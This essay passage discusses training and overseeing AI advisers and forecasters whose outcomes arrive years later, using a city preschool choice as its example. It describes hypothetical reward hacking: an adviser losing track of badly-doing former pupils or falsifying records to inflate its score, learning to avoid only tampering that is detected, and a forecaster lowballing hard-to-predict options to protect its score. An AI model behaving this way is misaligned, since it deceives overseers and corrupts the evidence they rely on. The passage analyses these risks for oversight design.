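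They prefer foresight because an agent might tamper with the outcomes an overseer observes. Suppose the preschool adviser also runs the programme and helps to keep track of its former pupils, 58 in 100 of whom are doing well at thirty. If the adviser lets the follow-up study lose touch with half of the other 42, then 58 of the 79 people left in the study, or 73%, will be doing well. An adviser whose reward depended on that study would therefore gain by losing track of former pupils who were doing badly. It would have no such incentive if the overseer settled the score in 2026.

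| Basis of the score | Can persuasive wording raise it? | Can later tampering raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast after hearing the adviser | Yes | No |
| An outcome from a simulator that hasn't heard the adviser | Much less | Only if the simulation lets the adviser keep acting |
| The real outcome | Only by changing what people do | Yes |

The greater danger depends on the adviser's job. If it makes a single recommendation and has no further role, there are no later steps for MONA to disconnect, and persuasion is the main worry. A single step can still be too large to judge well. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but a city can't divide the choice of a preschool programme into small steps whose effects are all easy to foresee. If the adviser goes on to choose the tests, hire the staff and manage the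 records, it has twenty-five years to make its earlier advice look good.

An overseer could combine the two remedies by having a forecaster who hasn't heard the adviser's case judge each action, and by giving the adviser no credit for later results. Neither paper tests this combination or involves outcomes that take years. The shoppers learned within minutes whether they had chosen well, and a computer could run the programming tests almost at once, so the researchers could check which agents had done better. They could not check two preschool advisers this way until 2051.

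MONA also allows a compromise between forecasting immediately and waiting for the end. The designers can count real rewards for a fixed number of steps and use the overseer's forecast for everything after that. In the preschool case, they would reward the adviser for the first year's results plus a forecast of the remaining twenty-four years, much as Christiano's overseer watches the short-run effects before giving a score. The adviser would then have a year to influence those results, and the children's test scores would probably be the easiest to influence.

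## Training on outcomes that arrive late

In 2051 the preschool children will be thirty, and the city will be able to compare its adviser's recommendation with how they turned out. It could then reward or penalise the adviser for the old recommendation, or correct the forecaster, meaning the person or AI assistant whose predictions set the adviser's score.

### Two uses for a late result

Suppose the forecaster predicted that 70 children in 100 would do well under programme B, and only 58 do. If the city rewards the adviser directly, the adviser receives a reward of 0.58 in 2051. If the city corrects the forecaster instead, the adviser keeps the 0.70 it received in 2026, and the forecaster receives a penalty of (0.70 − 0.58)² = 0.0144 for its error. Training then changes how the forecaster predicts, so later recommendations get a better-informed score as soon as they are made.

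A forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, so it gains as much from correctly predicting a bad result as a good one. An adviser whose reward depends on the children's results, by contrast, has a reason to tamper with the records, unless it received its whole reward in 2026, as under MONA.

This protection is incomplete. If advisers have tampered with the follow-up studies in many cities, the forecaster will learn that their programmes have excellent recorded results, and will score such programmes highly from the start. Reward hacking returned in a similar way when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. Punishing advisers for tampering discovered late is also risky. If a city discovers falsified records after five years and trains its adviser against falsifying them, the adviser may become honest, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that people discover within five years.

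Correcting the forecaster is also faster than rewarding the adviser directly, which requires waiting for the results of the adviser's own recommendations. The forecaster can learn from any case with a known result, including cases that began before the adviser existed. Developers can also train it on questions about elections or court cases, hoping that skill in weighing evidence carries over to questions about preschools.

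### Training forecasters on questions with known answers

Events from after a language model's training data ends can serve for training forecasters as well as for testing them, because people know the results and the model doesn't. The training has five steps:

1. They choose an event that took place after the model's data ends, and a date before the event.
2. They show the model a question about the event, along with news from before that date.
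3. The model reasons about the question and gives a probability, usually several times over.
4. They score each probability against the known result, for example with the Brier score.
5. Training makes the reasoning that led to better scores more likely.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, then added about 100,000 software-generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, seven combined forecasts from their best model had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.151 for the market's prices. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

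The standard training method rescales the scores for each question, which makes large penalties look much like small ones. An overconfident forecaster usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, so rescaling understates its worst mistakes. With the standard method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without rescaling, only 8% were, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers reduced both problems by adding penalties for them.

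Later projects also report gains. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 training questions that settled within days or weeks. Training lowered a larger model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. People at companies that develop forecasting tools wrote or co-wrote all three reports, so independent tests would be useful.

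Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, thought that waiting for new events would make training too slow, so they had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183 of the questions. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained became competitive with much larger ones. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, wait only a day. Each evening their system asks a model about 500 events and stores its searches and forecasts, and the next evening it looks up the answers to calculate the rewards. Three models generally improved over eight days of this training.

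None of these projects involves forecasts close to twenty-five years ahead. Even the example question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), about American tariffs on India, covers about six weeks. Some of what the models learn may still be useful over longer periods. Chandak and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on unrelated tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, though a city would need more than better calibration to decide which programme to fund.

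Training on twenty-five-year questions in the same way would require a model trained only on old text, like the pre-2001 model suggested for back-tests. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text written no later than 1913. It also mentions families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024.

Such models are still weak. The 1913 model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%. The models can also contain information from after their cutoff dates. Another team's model, which was supposed to contain nothing from after 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. Luo and colleagues tested their model's general ability and checked it for knowledge of later events, but they did not test whether it could learn to forecast those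 events.

### Learning one year at a time

Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the backgammon program, gets round the wait by correcting each estimate with the next one. Let *V*ₜ be a forecast, made in year *t*, of how many children in 100 will be doing well at thirty. A year later the forecaster has more evidence and makes a new forecast, *V*ₜ₊₁. Training then adjusts the earlier one:

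*V*ₜ ← *V*ₜ + *α*(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the adjustment. If the forecaster predicts 70 for a group of five-year-olds and 62 for the same group a year later, an *α* of 0.5 lowers its forecast for the next similar group of five-year-olds to 66. The full method also counts any reward received during the year, but in this example the only reward comes at thirty.

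The city could follow people of every age from five to twenty-nine for a single year, instead of following one group for twenty-five years. Each group would show how people change from one age to the next. The oldest group turns thirty and supplies real outcomes, which training uses to correct the forecasts for twenty-nine-year-olds and then for each younger age in turn. With stored records, a computer can repeat this process many times without waiting.

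This shortcut works only if a child with a given record today has the same prospects as a child with the same record had in the past. The records also have to reflect the programme's effects from one year to the next. If programme B improves children's self-control and no record between the ages of six and twenty shows it, the chain misses that benefit, just as a surrogate index built on test scores would.

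AI researchers apply the same idea over much shorter periods. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes training a reward model so that its score for an unfinished answer predicts its score for the finished one. One part of the training moves each early score toward the final score, and another moves each score toward the next. The researchers hold the final score fixed in the first part so that mistakes in the early scores don't distort it.

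Small errors can build up along a chain. Suppose that each year's forecast is 1% higher than the next year's forecast justifies. Over twenty links, the first forecast ends up about 22% too high (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). If 60 children in 100 will do well, the forecaster predicts 73. Someone checking a single link would probably miss the error, because it amounts to less than one child in 100. Comparing the first forecast with the real result would reveal the whole error, but only if somebody observes the end of the chain. If nobody does, a forecaster who predicts 90 every year is never corrected, because each forecast matches the next.

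Later forecasts aren't always better to train on, either. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that language models given a series of news items about the same question often overreacted to minor news, changing their forecasts when human forecasters kept theirs steady.

### Learning while the result is still pending

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model on a forecast made before the outcome is known but after some of the uncertainty has gone. This forecast could be a prediction market price or the model's own later estimate.

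Suppose programme B has a 60% chance of passing a review after five years. If it passes, it has an 80% chance of counting as a success when the children are thirty. If it fails, that chance is 30%. The right forecast of success at the start is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

When a forecaster is trained on final results, the targets are all ones and zeros, with a variance of 0.24. Training it instead on estimates made just after the review, which are either 0.8 or 0.3, reduces the variance to 0.06. The forecaster then needs about a quarter as many cases to reach the same precision, and each case is available twenty years sooner.

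Training on later estimates works if those estimates are right on average. If people overrate programmes that pass the review and give them a 90% chance, the forecaster will learn to forecast 66% at the start, and more cases will reinforce the error. Lee and colleagues therefore favour market forecasts when similar cases are scarce and real outcomes when such cases are plentiful. In some of their simulations, a forecast made partway through also had advantages.

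### How many cases it takes

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a difference between two groups:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² per group,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, each group needs about 1,570 cases. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

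In the earlier example, the share of children doing well had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across cities, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is one child in 100. Detecting that difference takes about 1,570 cities per programme if each city counts as one case. A city could get more cases by assigning individual children to the programmes by lottery, but those children would all live through the same recessions and go to the same local schools, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

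Many important decisions are too rare to provide enough outcomes for training. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections. At one every four years, 1,570 elections would take 6,280 years. Rarity is a bigger problem for rewarding an adviser directly than for training a forecaster, because the adviser needs results from many similar decisions. A forecaster can practise on thousands of unrelated questions, although these would teach it little about preschools.

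### Working out what caused the result

In 2051 the city could train its current adviser on the choices its 2026 adviser made, but those choices suited the schools and jobs of that time. The old results would be more useful for correcting a forecaster, because a forecast can account for what has changed. But Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic data from a boom may do badly in a downturn.

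Someone also has to decide which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame. This is called credit assignment, and it is hard for AI systems even over three months. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), AI agents bought stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over ninety days. In most tests, restaurants that received less than they had ordered placed smaller orders over the following weeks. An agent could prevent this by paying extra for emergency supplies.

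Only three of sixteen models earned more on average than a simple fixed rule for buying stock. In 69 of the 323 runs examined in which customers reacted to short deliveries, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the falling orders. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69 runs. One agent blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the protection until day 71. Another had happened to protect two customers early. By day 10 it could see that their orders had held up while those of the other four had roughly halved, and it protected the rest that morning.

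That agent succeeded because it had a comparison group. A city could create one by assigning places in the two programmes by lottery. But if the adviser then chooses teachers, tests and timetables for years, the result at thirty reflects hundreds of its decisions, and the lottery provides a comparison group for only the first.

Bansal and colleagues also trained a smaller model, starting it from situations saved from earlier runs. On a business it had never seen, the model withdrew protection from customers about once per run, compared with 5.8 times without the training. Its profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Protecting customers consistently also exposed another weakness, which was that the model stocked too little early on and then had to rely on expensive emergency supplies.

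In a simulation, researchers can also replay a decision with the other option. Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which two models had noted that they should order more stock, and replayed them with the orders placed. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A city can't replay a childhood programme, so it can't observe how the same children would have done under the other programme.

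This makes some mistakes last much longer than others. If the forecaster overrates a programme, cities fund it and the results eventually expose the error, but if it underrates one, no city funds it and no results arrive. The forecaster therefore becomes more accurate about the programmes cities already run and stays wrong about the ones they avoid. Keeping the avoided programmes going in a few schools could correct this, especially if the city chose the schools at random, and would also preserve the city's options.

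### Forecasts that change what they predict

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues describe the outcomes they train on as independent of the model. This is reasonable for a research model that nobody consults about an election, but an overseer's forecast determines which preschool programme the adviser learns to recommend. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence the outcomes they describe.

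Suppose that good teachers apply to programme B if the forecaster predicts success, and 70 children in 100 then do well. If it predicts a poor result, the teachers stay away and only 50 do well. Forecasts of 70 and 50 would both come true, so training the forecaster for accuracy wouldn't favour either one, and a forecaster with a perfect record might be keeping good teachers away from a programme that would do well with them.

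Scoring forecasts only for the programmes that cities fund creates another bad incentive. The forecaster can protect its score by giving low forecasts to programmes it finds hard to predict, because cities are then less likely to fund them. In the preschool case, this would probably count against programmes that aim at friendship. The overseer could reduce both problems by having the forecaster make some predictions about programmes that cities have already chosen, and keeping those predictions sealed until the results are in.

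### Measurability bias in hindsight

Waiting for the outcomes does not solve the problem of measurable goals. In 2051 the city can ask the children whether they have close friends instead of predicting it. But someone will still have to judge whether they have good lives, whereas their earnings will already be on record.

When projects train forecasters, the need for clear answers can easily narrow what the model learns. Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of their generated questions in a first check, most often because the article didn't settle the answer clearly. They also left out long written forecasts because they didn't know how to grade them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues dropped questions without a confident answer. Han and colleagues found no answer in time for an average of 36% of their questions, and discarded them. These choices are sensible for research on forecasting, but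 a city that followed them would train its forecaster on earnings and leave out friendship because it is harder to measure.

Training on real outcomes could then create a new bias. Take the earlier example of a hundred proposals, and suppose the forecaster is at first equally poor at judging the fifty measurable proposals and the fifty hard-to-measure ones, with a reliability of 0.3 for each kind. The best proposal of each kind looks worth about 1.2, so the city has no reason to prefer either kind. Now suppose that training on tax and health records raises the reliability for measurable proposals to 0.8 and leaves the other at 0.3. The best measurable proposal now looks worth 2.0, and the city will nearly always choose that kind.

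A city that also asked people about their lives would do better, but their answers would contain more error than tax records. Suppose 2,000 people attended each programme, programme A raised earnings by 0.1 standard deviations, and programme B improved people's lives by the same amount. With accurate tax records, the city would have about an 89% chance of detecting the gain in earnings. If half the variation in its ratings of people's lives were error, it would have only about a 61% chance of detecting the improvement in their lives. A city that acted only on statistically significant results would therefore favour A more often, even if it valued both benefits equally.

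More interviews can reduce random error, but they can't settle what counts as a good life. The programmes may also have influenced the people who now have to judge. Someone who spent preschool on letters and numbers may have learned to value achievement, and someone who has never had close friends may not know what is missing. Even so, people at thirty know much about their lives that no forecaster could have known when they were five, so even a noisy answer from them would probably be much better evidence than the old forecast. If the city collects such answers, waiting should weaken the preference for measurable goals, though some of it will remain.

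### What an amplified overseer could add in 2051

By then, an amplified overseer could judge how people's lives had actually gone. Lundberg and colleagues learned things from 40 families that years of surveys had missed, and AI assistants could interview all 4,000 former pupils in a similar way. The assistants could ask everyone about the same parts of life and follow up on vague answers, and several of them could rate each account separately. If this cut the share of error in the ratings from half to a fifth, the city's chance of detecting programme B's benefit would rise from 61% to about 81%.

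Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for questions without a clear answer, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. A model that judges such a question in hindsight has evidence that nobody had when the forecast was made, so its judgment can help train a forecaster even though no record settles the question.

The overseer could also work out why a forecast failed. If a recession in 2045 hurt everyone, the forecaster should perhaps allow for more uncertainty, but it shouldn't conclude that play is bad for children. If the overseer in 2026 ignored a report that pointed to the problem, the forecaster should learn to give such reports more weight. Assistants could look for signs that someone had tampered with the follow-up records.

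If the assistants shared a mistaken idea of a good life, they would apply it to all 4,000 people, and the forecaster would learn it as fact. Researchers could show former pupils what the assistants concluded about their lives and ask whether they agree. This would catch some misunderstandings, but it would miss any that the former pupils share.

Much of this work depends on what the city saves in 2026. Han and colleagues' system stores each forecast, and the searches behind it, for one day. The city would have to keep its forecasts for twenty-five years, along with the evidence and reasoning behind them and the proposals it rejected. It would also have to stay in touch with the children. The corrections could then improve the choice made for children who are five in 2051.
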